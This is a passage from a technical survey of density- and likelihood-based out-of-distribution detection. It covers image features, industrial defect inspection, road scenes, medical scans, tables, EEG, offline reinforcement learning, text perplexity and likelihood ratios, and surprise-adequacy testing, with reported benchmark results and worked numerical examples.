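| One-class methods | One level set of the density | All kernel weights are equal, or the density falls with distance from the centre | Ranking away from the boundary; features that collapse to a point |

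## How well do density scores work in computer vision?

In image classification, researchers now mostly estimate density on learned features instead of pixels. These features are usually the few hundred or few thousand numbers in a classifier's second-to-last layer. Järve and colleagues tested how much using features helps on the OpenOOD benchmark. They used pretrained ResNet-18 classifiers, a common small design, to extract 512 features per image. They trained a diffusion model on these features and used the probability-flow equation to compute likelihoods.

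The table compares the result with simpler density models of the same features and with two detectors that use the same classifiers. The AUROC values are averages over several foreign datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
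| Density at the noise end | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Kernel estimate | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Rescaled class probability | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.908 |

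The score in the second row is the Gaussian density of the point in the noise that an input maps to, without the correction for stretching. The single Gaussian treats the features as independent.

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model's likelihood performs almost as well as nearest neighbours. It detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, whereas several of the pixel models scored around 0.1. On ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, the likelihood performs poorly. Its near-OOD AUROC is 0.522, barely better than chance, while the single Gaussian reaches 0.709. The Gaussian took less than a minute to fit on a laptop processor, and the diffusion model took about 19 hours to train on a graphics card.

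Järve and colleagues used the same network for all three datasets, and they suspect that it was too small, or trained too briefly, to capture 200 classes. Diffusion models learn the noisier levels first, and early in training the density at the noise end separated foreign inputs when the full likelihood did not. The density at the noise end is also the better of the two on ImageNet-200, which fits the explanation that the model was undertrained. On CIFAR-100 there were signs of overfitting instead, because the likelihoods of new familiar images had drifted away from those of the training images. Järve and colleagues leave other network designs to future work, so nobody yet knows whether a larger model would improve the ImageNet-200 result.

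The kernel estimate's low scores probably have a different cause. In 512 dimensions with a narrow bandwidth, it should rank inputs in much the same order as the distance to the nearest neighbour does. Yet on near CIFAR-10, the neighbour method scores 0.906 and the kernel estimate 0.596. One difference is that the neighbour method divides each feature vector by its length. Differences in length also cause trouble for Gaussian scores.

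### What the features leave out

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes, so very different images can end up with nearly the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse, and the earlier network that mapped dogs onto cats is an example. A density model fitted to such features cannot recover the information they leave out.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the information needed for detection is missing from a classifier's features. For several ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. They call the linear classifier an oracle because no real monitor has such out-of-distribution examples to train on, and they treat one minus its AUROC as an error that no feature-based score can avoid. This error was still more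 than 5% on the new classes of ImageNet-OOD for the largest network they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data.

This bound is approximate, because a linear classifier can miss information that a distance would capture. Suppose one feature follows N(0, 1) for familiar images and N(0, 100) for foreign ones. The best linear rule has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, because both groups are centred on zero, but the distance from zero has an AUROC of 0.94. The oracle's error therefore only estimates what the features lack, and the lowest achievable error could be smaller.

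Real detectors fall well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues traced much of the gap to irrelevant features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and foreign features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

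Extra directions can greatly weaken a density score because their random variation obscures the difference between foreign and familiar images. For example, if all directions are independent and Gaussian, and foreign images differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in a single direction, a score that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 31 uninformative directions lowers the AUROC to about 0.76, and adding 511 lowers it to about 0.58.

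An engineer cannot make this selection in advance. The 32 directions that worked best against ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score, which is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, gave little or no improvement for the vision transformers.

### Remedies for feature collapse

One remedy is spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It works together with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c below 1, two different inputs stay apart:

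(1 − c) × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) × ‖x − x′‖.

With c = 0.5, each layer preserves at least half of the distance, so ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of it. The bound is therefore weak for a deep network, although the distance may actually shrink much less.

Spectral normalization preserves distances in pixel space, where two photographs of the same dog can be further apart than photographs of a dog and a cat. Avoiding feature collapse is also not enough for reliable detection, since normalizing flows lose no information and can still assign higher density to images of house numbers than to their own training images. Järve and colleagues deliberately used ordinary features because spectral normalization can improve detection by changing the features, which can make a density model look better than it is.

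Broader training also helps, because a network that learns thousands of categories needs more features than one that separates cats from trucks. Li and colleagues found that larger models and datasets reduce the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD, but extremely slowly.

Outlier exposure directly trains the network to learn the missing differences. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy on altered images of its own classes fell by more than 10%, because the method had trained it to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images. This is a serious drawback if the system needs to keep working in fog or with a new camera.

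### Does a better fit give a better detector?

Li and colleagues also compared how well density models fit ID data with how well they detect OOD images. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with one component per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction a variance of 1. As they did so, the mixture fit ID data steadily worse but detected OOD images steadily better. For normalizing flows of different sizes trained on portraits, they found no consistent relation between the likelihood the flows assigned to portraits and their AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images.

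The cruder model may work better because of the inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the most weight to directions in which in-distribution images vary least. A direction with a variance of 0.01 has a weight of 100 in the squared distance. Moving the covariance matrix halfway to the identity matrix raises that variance to 0.505 and reduces the weight to about 2. This helps if such directions are of little use for detecting out-of-distribution images.

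*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result, that features which fit a Gaussian model better also work better for detecting foreign images. The work started from a puzzling case in which the more accurate of two networks was worse at detection. A SwinV2 network classified ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, but its Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a collection of new classes from which researchers had removed any ImageNet objects. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

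They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If 1,024 features were independent standard Gaussians, the lengths would average 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The lengths in the SwinV2 network varied far more, both within and between classes. Distances increased with vector length, whether or not the image was out-of-distribution. Plain black images and other simple patterns produced short vectors, so the monitor often accepted them.

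They fix this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the class means and the shared covariance. Suppose one class has features of length 10 with a sideways standard deviation of 1, and an equally large class has features of length 40 with a sideways standard deviation of 4. The shared standard deviation is about 2.9. A foreign image 4 units to the side of the first class's centre is then only 1.4 shared standard deviations away, although it is 4 of that class's own standard deviations away. After the division, both classes have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the foreign image is about 3.7 standard deviations away.

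Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five foreign datasets. The table gives the average FPR95:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Highest class probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% |

The relative score subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, so it is a density ratio in feature space with that Gaussian as the background model. Normalisation reduced the ordinary score's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% for the SwinV2 network on NINCO. The network also passed all 17 tests with synthetic images, such as single colours and noise, after failing 10 of them without normalisation.

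These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. Li and colleagues distorted the model while using the same features, whereas Müller and Hein fitted the same form of model to different features. "Better fit" also means different things in the two studies. Müller and Hein checked whether the features had the shape of a Gaussian and whether classes had similar spreads. They did not rank feature spaces by likelihood, and such a ranking would be meaningless because rescaling the features changes every density. The architecture in Li and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet-50, is also one of three exceptions in the larger study, where normalisation raised its average FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%.

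More elaborate density models have not yet outperformed the Gaussian at this scale. Müller and Hein report that attempts to fit full Gaussian mixtures to the features of pretrained ImageNet classifiers have so far failed, and that smaller successes relied on changes to training such as spectral normalization. Even at the best average in the table, the monitor accepts about a third of foreign images at its usual threshold.

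### Factory inspection

Density scores have been much more successful at finding defects in manufactured goods. The training set contains only good examples of one product, usually photographed from the same angle. A scratch or a missing piece affects a small part of the image, so inspection systems score each patch separately.

Scoring patches separately makes small defects easier to detect. Suppose an image has 1,024 patches whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a defect raises one of them by 6. The sum over all patches has a standard deviation of 32, so the defect hardly changes it, and the AUROC for whole images is about 0.55. The highest score among 1,024 normal patches is typically around 3.2, which the defective patch nearly always exceeds, so using the highest score instead of the sum raises the AUROC above 0.99. However, each patch also adds a chance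 of a false alarm. A threshold that flags 1% of normal patches would flag about ten in every defect-free image.

PaDiM, a method from 2020, fits a separate Gaussian at each patch position. It passes the good training images through a pretrained classifier, takes features from layers that still form a grid over the image, and fits a Gaussian to the features at each grid position. It then scores each patch of a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian for that position. The grid of scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph, shows where the defect is, and the highest score is the score for the whole image.

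PaDiM needs enough defect-free images to estimate each Gaussian. A covariance matrix estimated from four images can capture variation in at most three directions, while the features have far more dimensions. *CLIP Meets Diffusion* (2025) reports results with few defect-free examples on MVTec AD, the standard set of inspection images. PaDiM's average AUROC was 0.766 with one example and 0.804 with four. PatchCore, which compares patches with their nearest stored neighbours, reached 0.834 and 0.888. PaDiM's results also varied widely between products. With one example, it reached 0.966 on carpet, which looks much the same everywhere, and 0.577 on cables.

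Normalizing flows replace the Gaussian with a more flexible density. According to *PatchFlow* (2026), DifferNet combined an older image classifier with a flow built from coupling layers. CFLOW-AD then gave the flow information about each patch's position, and FastFlow took its features from vision transformers. *PatchFlow* adds that these models tend to be slow and need a lot of compute. They use a pretrained network because flows trained on raw images detect defects poorly, according to *Multi-Flow* (2025). The flow in *Multi-Flow* estimates the likelihood at each position in the image, and the resulting map is the anomaly score.

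Some newer flows also use examples of defects. *ResAD++* (2025) works on residual features, the differences between a patch's features and the closest ones from normal reference images, so that one model can serve many products. Training maps normal residuals to a Gaussian centred on 0 and abnormal ones to a Gaussian centred on 1. For a patch that the flow maps to the C numbers z₁, …, z_C, the log-ratio of the abnormal to the normal density is

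Σᵢ zᵢ − C/2.

The score is a density ratio, so the correction for stretching cancels. How well the score works depends on whether the defects in training resemble those on the production line.

The original inspection benchmarks no longer distinguish the best methods. *Kaputt* (2025) cites AUROCs of up to 99.9% on MVTec AD and a similar benchmark, VisA. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced eight harder scenarios with more than 8,000 images, covering transparent objects, overlapping objects and very small defects, among other challenges. It measures performance by AU-PRO, which is based on the share of each defect's area that the monitor marks, averaged over defects. If a monitor marks all of a 900-pixel scratch but misses a 100-pixel hole, it finds 90% of the defective pixels, but its average overlap is 50%.

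Leading methods stayed below 60% average AU-PRO on the new scenarios. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods fall below 30% on the scenarios with cans and rice. These figures cover several kinds of detector, so the problem is not specific to density scores. The printed patterns on cans deform in different ways, and grains of rice have no fixed positions. A Gaussian for each position must therefore be wide enough to accept many arrangements, so it also accepts small defects. Patch scores have a further weakness in a scenario with fruit jelly, where the monitor has to check whether the mix of ingredients is plausible, because every patch of a faulty jar might look normal by itself.

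Changes in lighting are another difficulty. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, supplies defect-free images for training but includes unfamiliar lighting in the test data. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in a competition on this dataset, describes two hidden test sets that show the same scenes, one under the training light and one under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar light. A density model may rate a shadow as less likely than a faint scratch, and likelihood alone can't show that only the scratch is a defect.

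The competition also uses a measure that depends on the threshold, the F1 score for pixels:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of defective pixels that the monitor marks, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of good pixels it marks. In a one-million-pixel image with a 100-pixel defect, a monitor that marks the whole defect and 1% of the good pixels has an F1 of only 2%, although its pixel-level AUROC is at least 0.99.

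Fixed camera angles explain part of the earlier success. *Kaputt* contains more than 230,000 images from retail logistics, where products arrive in many different poses, and leading methods perform much worse on it than on factory images. When a product is turned, almost every position in the image has the wrong features for a method like PaDiM.

### Unknown objects on the road

A driving system that labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian may have no label for a mattress or a sheep. Fishyscapes, an early benchmark for this problem, inserts foreign objects into street photographs, and methods must score every pixel. One of its baseline methods fits normalizing flows to the intermediate features of the labelling network. These features keep their positions in the image, so the densities form a map of it, as in factory inspection.

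A single score for the whole frame would miss most objects because they cover so little of it. An obstacle of 50 × 50 pixels covers 0.12% of a 2,048 × 1,024 image. Whole-frame scores suit changes that affect the entire view, such as fog. Street scenes also vary far more than photographs of a single product, so a pixel's position is less useful for predicting what should be there.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) compute a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel from the 19 class probabilities that the network assigns to it, rather than from its colour or learned features. For each class, they fit a Gaussian to the probabilities of up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. They then measure a new pixel's distance to the Gaussian of its predicted class and withhold the label if the distance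 is too large.

A stricter threshold leaves fewer labelled pixels but should remove the mistakes first. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, and coverage as the share of pixels that keep a label. Suppose 100 pixels either belong to a class or receive its label, and 80 of them are labelled correctly, so the risk is 20%. If the monitor rejects 10 errors and 10 correct pixels, 70 of the remaining 80 are correct. The risk falls to 12.5%, and the coverage of these pixels falls to 80%. That would meet the study's example requirements of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage.

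The tests covered three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of images from mostly German cities, and included images from other datasets recorded in Germany, the United States and Israel. The distance drastically reduced risk on the unfamiliar datasets too, but it also lowered coverage. This is good evidence that the score finds wrong labels among familiar classes. The evidence is weaker for unknown objects, because the score uses only the class probabilities. If the network labels a mattress as road with its usual confidence, the distance is small and the label stays. Averages over pixels could also hide such an error, since a small obstacle barely changes risk or coverage.

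### Medical images

Both whole-image and local scores are also used on medical images. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) scores whole images. It takes features from a ResNet-18 that already performs the medical task, divides each feature vector by its length and fits a flow with four coupling layers. The flow's likelihood indicates whether the image resembles the training data. This method leaves the original classifier unchanged and takes little computation, but its single score doesn't show which part of an image is unusual. It is better suited to detecting a scan of the wrong body part than a small lesion, which may barely change the combined features.

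Dividing the vectors by their length helped the Mahalanobis score, but it creates a problem for a flow. The normalised vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere, and a surface has no volume. In principle, a sufficiently flexible flow could therefore raise the likelihood without limit by concentrating its density ever closer to that surface, much as an image model can place spikes of density on whole-number pixel values. A flow with four layers may be too limited to do this to a great extent, but a rising likelihood during training would still not prove that it had learned which directions on the sphere are common.

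Reconstruction can show where an abnormality lies. One method adds noise to a new scan, removes it with a diffusion model trained on healthy scans, and compares the result with the original. Regions that the model replaces with healthier-looking tissue stand out as differences. Järve and colleagues describe a version by Graham and colleagues that repeats this at several noise levels and combines the error in pixel values with a measure of visual similarity. Like other reconstruction errors, the resulting score tracks density only indirectly.

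A one-pixel example shows why the noise level matters. Let healthy values follow N(0, 1), let a lesion have the value 5, and add noise with standard deviation σ. The best reconstruction is the noisy value divided by 1 + σ².

| Noise σ | Average error at the lesion | Typical error at healthy pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 1.00 |

With faint noise, the model reproduces the lesion almost perfectly, so the error there can't be distinguished from the errors at healthy pixels. Strong noise removes the lesion but also the patient's own healthy anatomy, so errors grow there too. In this example, the lesion still stands out more than the healthy anatomy. In a real scan, a healthy organ with an unusual shape could produce errors as large as those of a small tumour, which is a reason to compare several noise levels.

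Tissue slides are so large that software usually analyses them in tiles, which makes local scores possible without a reconstruction. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) presents TRUECAM, which distinguishes two types of lung cancer. It removes ambiguous tiles before the diagnosis and screens out slides from other organs. The test set for this screening was 631 slides of non-lung cancers. TRUECAM uses a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which combines the remedy for feature collapse described above with an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. This layer can flag inputs far from the training data, but TRUECAM is not strictly a density monitor because the layer doesn't estimate how probability is distributed among familiar inputs.

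## Do likelihood scores work better on data other than images?

The explanations for the failure on images have different implications for other data. If the failure comes from the large number of values per input, likelihood should work on tables with few columns. If it comes from the close relation between neighbouring pixels, likelihood should also do poorly on any other smooth signal. And if out-of-distribution images score well because they are simpler than the training images, simple out-of-distribution inputs should also score well in every other kind of data.

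### Tabular data

A row in a table might hold a patient's test results or a machine's readings, and usually has fewer than 100 values. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, used the likelihood of a normalizing flow to find anomalous rows in all 47 tables of the public collection ADBench. They trained the flow and 13 other detectors on half of the normal rows, then tested them on the other half together with the anomalies.

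The flow had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858, and the next best detector averaged 0.836. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one table, of yeast data, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the other detectors were also below 0.5. Plain likelihood also did better on average than the typicality test, which was meant to fix it. Kim and colleagues tuned every detector's settings on these same tables, including the anomalies, so all of the averages are somewhat too high.

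They do not treat a low AUROC by itself as the counterintuitive behaviour known from images, because a dataset may be hard for every detector. Their definition has two conditions:

- More than a share β of the other detectors have a higher AUROC than the likelihood.
- Even the narrowest of these wins is larger than a margin γ.

No table met both conditions for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and none could have, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. Lowering γ to 0.002 still produced no case, but a single detector narrowly beating the flow is enough to break the second condition. If likelihood had an AUROC of 0.10, twelve detectors had 0.95 and one had 0.11, the result would not count as counterintuitive under the definition. The AUROCs themselves are stronger evidence, since likelihood fell below 0.5 on only one of 47 tables and never lost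 by a large margin.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that tables have few dimensions. They extend the entropy argument to show that, when foreign inputs are sufficiently more predictable than familiar ones, their possible advantage in average log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of values. If familiar values follow N(0, 1) and foreign values have the same mean but 80% of the standard deviation, a perfect density has an AUROC of 0.43 with one value per input, which is already below the 0.5 expected by chance. The AUROC falls to 0.25 with ten values and 0.013 with a hundred.

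Their experiment with images shows the same thing. They compressed images into a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained flows on those. With CelebA portraits as the training data and house numbers (SVHN) as the out-of-distribution set, the AUROC rose from 0.121 with 1,024 components to 0.471 with 30. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it rose from 0.231 to 0.314. Even with about as few features as an ordinary table, the flows tended to rate house numbers as more likely than images like those they were trained on.

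The second reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than the pixels of an image. To measure this, Kim and colleagues estimate how many directions the data really vary in and divide by the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has about 11 such directions for 3,072 values, a ratio of 0.4%, while a table of waveforms has about 17 for 21 values, or 81%. But most of the gap between these ratios comes from images having far more values, since 11 and 17 are not very different, so the measure does not separate correlation from dimension. Kim and colleagues also leave out raw genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of closely related features and might behave more like images.

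### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments from 19 electrodes, each sampled 100 times per second. Each segment has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image, and successive measurements are closely related, as neighbouring pixels are.

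The OOD inputs are altered copies of the test recordings, so every OOD segment has an unaltered counterpart. The table gives the AUROC of four scores, all computed from the same model, on recordings from a large hospital dataset. The noise-space test is the one Bomatter and Gouk helped develop.

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
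| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Electrodes in random order | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Voltages measured against one electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

The first two alterations make the signal look smoother to the model, and likelihood fails on them as badly as it does on images. Among the unaltered test segments, the ones with the highest likelihoods had completely flat channels, and the ones with the lowest had large artefacts.

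Shuffling the electrodes has the opposite effect. Reordering the channels does not make a recording more predictable, so shuffled segments have at least as much entropy as unshuffled ones. By the entropy identity, only the mismatch can then change the average log-likelihood under an accurate model, and it can only lower it. Likelihood beats both typicality and density of states on this alteration because those two-sided tests lose some power by guarding against a reversal that does not occur here.

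Bomatter and Gouk started with 125 training segments from 25 people and added more. As the training set grew, likelihood's AUROC on the wrongly sampled recordings fell, while the other generative scores generally improved. The ranking of the scores also varied between datasets. On a second dataset, from 1,122 people, density of states beat the noise-space test in 6 of 15 conditions.

These errors would matter in a clinic. A classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal dropped from 80.5% accuracy on the unaltered test data to 67.5% when an equal number of wrongly sampled copies were mixed in. This implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the copies alone, little better than chance. A likelihood monitor would have rated most of the copies as more in-distribution than the originals. The classifier's highest class probability would not have caught them either, with an AUROC of 0.383.

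### Keeping a control policy near its data

A density can also restrain a system while it learns. In offline reinforcement learning, a control policy learns from recorded data without trying out actions in the real world. Some methods let it practise in a simulator learned from the same records, and it may then drift into situations where the simulator is wrong. GORMPO, the method for which Tumay and colleagues compared density models, fits a density to pairs of an action a and the state s′ that followed it. It replaces each simulated reward r with

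r − λ × tanh(max(τ − log p(s′, a), 0)),

where τ is a threshold and λ sets the size of the penalty. With τ = −10, a simulated step with a log-density of −9 costs nothing, one at −10.5 costs 0.46λ, and one at −15 costs almost the full λ. The tanh function caps the penalty, so one extremely low density cannot swamp the reward.

The best density model for detection usually also gave the best policy, though the gains on simulated robots were often small. Adding the best penalty to a strong existing method raised the average score from 104.0 to 106.0 on one task and from 116.0 to 118.0 on another, over three runs each. On a third task, a one-legged hopping robot, the best detector, a normalizing flow, barely changed the score (95.2 to 95.5), while the worst, a diffusion model, raised it to 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's likelihoods were so low that the penalty was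 close to its maximum almost everywhere. If so, it penalized simulated states in general and did little to single out the out-of-distribution ones.

They also trained policies for reducing the support a heart pump gives patients, but tested them only in a simulator. Abiomed, which makes the pump, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

None of this tests whether the densities assign high likelihood to simple foreign inputs. The foreign data in the detection experiments were copies of the recorded data with a shift and added noise, so they were no simpler than the originals.

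### Text and the effect of length

A language model assigns a probability, rather than a density, to a sequence of tokens, so its scores don't depend on a choice of coordinates as continuous densities do. However, text length causes a similar problem. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short texts, which have less total entropy, usually have a higher probability than long ones, whatever their subject.

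Suppose a model trained on long forum posts assigns a probability of 0.25 to each token in a familiar 200-token post and 0.05 to each token in a foreign 20-token sentence.

| Text | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar post | 200 | −277.3 | −1.39 | 4 |
| Foreign sentence | 20 | −59.9 | −3.00 | 20 |

The raw log-likelihood is 217 nats higher for the foreign sentence. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token.

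Dividing by length leaves some distortions. Averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over hundreds, so short familiar texts will cause more false alarms. Text with common phrasing still scores well on any subject, and repetitive text scores even better. If a text consists of a 10-token foreign sentence written five times, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.9 after that, the perplexity is about 2, lower than that of the familiar post.

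### Which changes in text does likelihood catch?

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) separated semantic shift from background shift. In background shift, the style or subject changes but the task stays the same, as when a system trained to judge film reviews receives restaurant reviews. The paper compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, with the highest class probability of a similar-sized classifier.

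Perplexity did better than class probability on 11 of 12 background shifts. With short film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset) as training data and Yelp business reviews as the out-of-distribution set, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.575 for class probability. Class probability did better on both semantic shifts, for example with 0.789 against 0.602 when new topics appeared in the news. This fits what the two scores measure, since most words in a text have little to do with its class.

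The background alarms are not always useful. The classifier trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews than on its own test data, so an alarm there would have stopped a system that was working. But a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy when Arora and colleagues tested it on sentences from a new source, and perplexity detected that shift with an AUROC of 0.946.

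### Comparing two language models

Because most language models are now fine-tuned versions of a general one, a natural reference distribution is often already available. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the score

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less likely, or raised its probability less than it did for familiar texts. Both models score the same tokens, so much of the effect of length cancels. If the pretrained model gives each token of the earlier forum post a probability of 0.20, the log-ratio is 200 × log(0.20/0.25) = −44.6. If it gives each token of the foreign sentence a probability of 0.06, the log-ratio is 20 × log(0.06/0.05) = 3.6, so the foreign sentence now has the higher score.

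The raw likelihood of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008 with newsgroup posts as training data and SST-2 sentences as the foreign set, while the ratio had 1.000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the raw likelihood's failure to length, because the posts are much longer than the sentences. The test is easy, though, since an earlier method based on distances between learned features also reached 1.000. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant in which the foreign requests resemble the familiar ones, the ratio improved the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917, but a method that used the class labels reached 0.982.

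The ratio relies on out-of-distribution texts being ordinary language, which spam often isn't. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, raw likelihood detected spam better than the ratio, at 0.960 against 0.866. Deliberate misspellings are improbable under both models, so dividing one probability by the other discards part of the evidence. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, at 0.991 against 0.721.

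Detection is even harder on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the likelihood ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214 against general questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer the question and computed the ratio on the answer. Questions outside the fine-tuning domain tend to produce odd answers, such as a pointless calculation. Scoring the answer raised the AUROC to 0.638 for the mathematics model and from 0.246 to 0.908 for a legal model.

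Text remained difficult when detectors used learned features instead of tokens. In 2026, Kim and colleagues fitted their flow to features of five text datasets. It beat the other deep detectors on four of them, but its AUROC ranged only from 0.501 on film reviews to 0.759 on news.

### Dimension, correlation and complexity

The number of values per input has more effect on how badly likelihood fails than on whether it fails. The EEG model scored 3,800 values per input in every test, but its AUROC ranged from 0.016 to 0.950 depending on the alteration. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.875 on the widest table in ADBench, which describes internet advertisements with 1,555 features.

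High dimension can also cause a different kind of error. Kim and colleagues trained flows to separate two Gaussians with different means and equal entropy. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension rose into the thousands, although a perfect model would not fail here. The problem disappeared when they changed the network's activation function, so it probably comes from how the flow learns.

Local correlation is harder to rule out as an explanation. It is stronger in EEG signals than in most tables, and likelihood does worse on EEG, as the account based on coupling layers would predict. However, the EEG model has no coupling layers, and language models wrongly scored short texts as in-distribution even though text has no hidden pixels to fill in. Correlation may matter mainly because smoothing a signal increases its correlation, which lowers its entropy.

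Low complexity accounts for the widest range of failures, including those on smoothed recordings, flat channels, and short or repetitive texts. It might also explain why likelihood scores rarely fail on tables, if anomalous rows are usually more scattered than normal ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the entropies of real tables are unknown, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a likelihood monitor could still miss anomalies in a table with only a few columns when those anomalies are unusually uniform, such as readings from a sensor stuck near its average value.

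## How are the scores used in software systems?

Before a system's release, out-of-distribution scores help testers decide which inputs to try and which to label. A high score suggests that an input is unlike the training data and so may expose a fault. After release, operators use the scores to trigger alarms that hand control to a person or a simpler program, because a high score is a reason not to trust the output.

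### Surprise adequacy

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the program's code their tests run. This tells them little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on learned weights and not on which lines of code run. An early substitute counted the neurons that a test set activates above some threshold. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how far the network's internal response to an input departs from its responses to the training data. Their likelihood-based version is a kernel density estimate on learned features:

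1. Run every training input through the network and record the activations of one chosen layer. Discard neurons whose activations hardly vary.
2. Group the recordings by the class that the network predicts, and fit a kernel density to each group.
3. For a new input x with predicted class c, record the activations a(x) and compute surprise(x) = −log p_c(a(x)), where p_c is the density for class c.

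Grouping by class makes the score more sensitive. If the network labels a cat as a truck, the activations may be ordinary for the training set as a whole but rare among trucks.

To judge a whole test set, Kim and colleagues choose an upper limit U on surprise, divide the range from 0 to U into equal intervals, and calculate coverage, the share of intervals that contain at least one input's score. With U = 100 and ten intervals, inputs with surprises of 3, 8, 14, 55 and 130 cover three intervals, so the coverage is 30%. The input at 130 is above the limit, which excludes extremely surprising inputs because they may be irrelevant, as a traffic sign is to an animal classifier.

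Coverage depends on the scale of the density, which is arbitrary. If the layer has 100 recorded neurons, doubling every activation adds 100 × log 2, or about 69, to every surprise. Halving the next layer's weights would compensate, so the network would make the same predictions but have a very different coverage. A density above 1 gives a negative surprise, which falls outside the range. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only for the same network, layer and limit.

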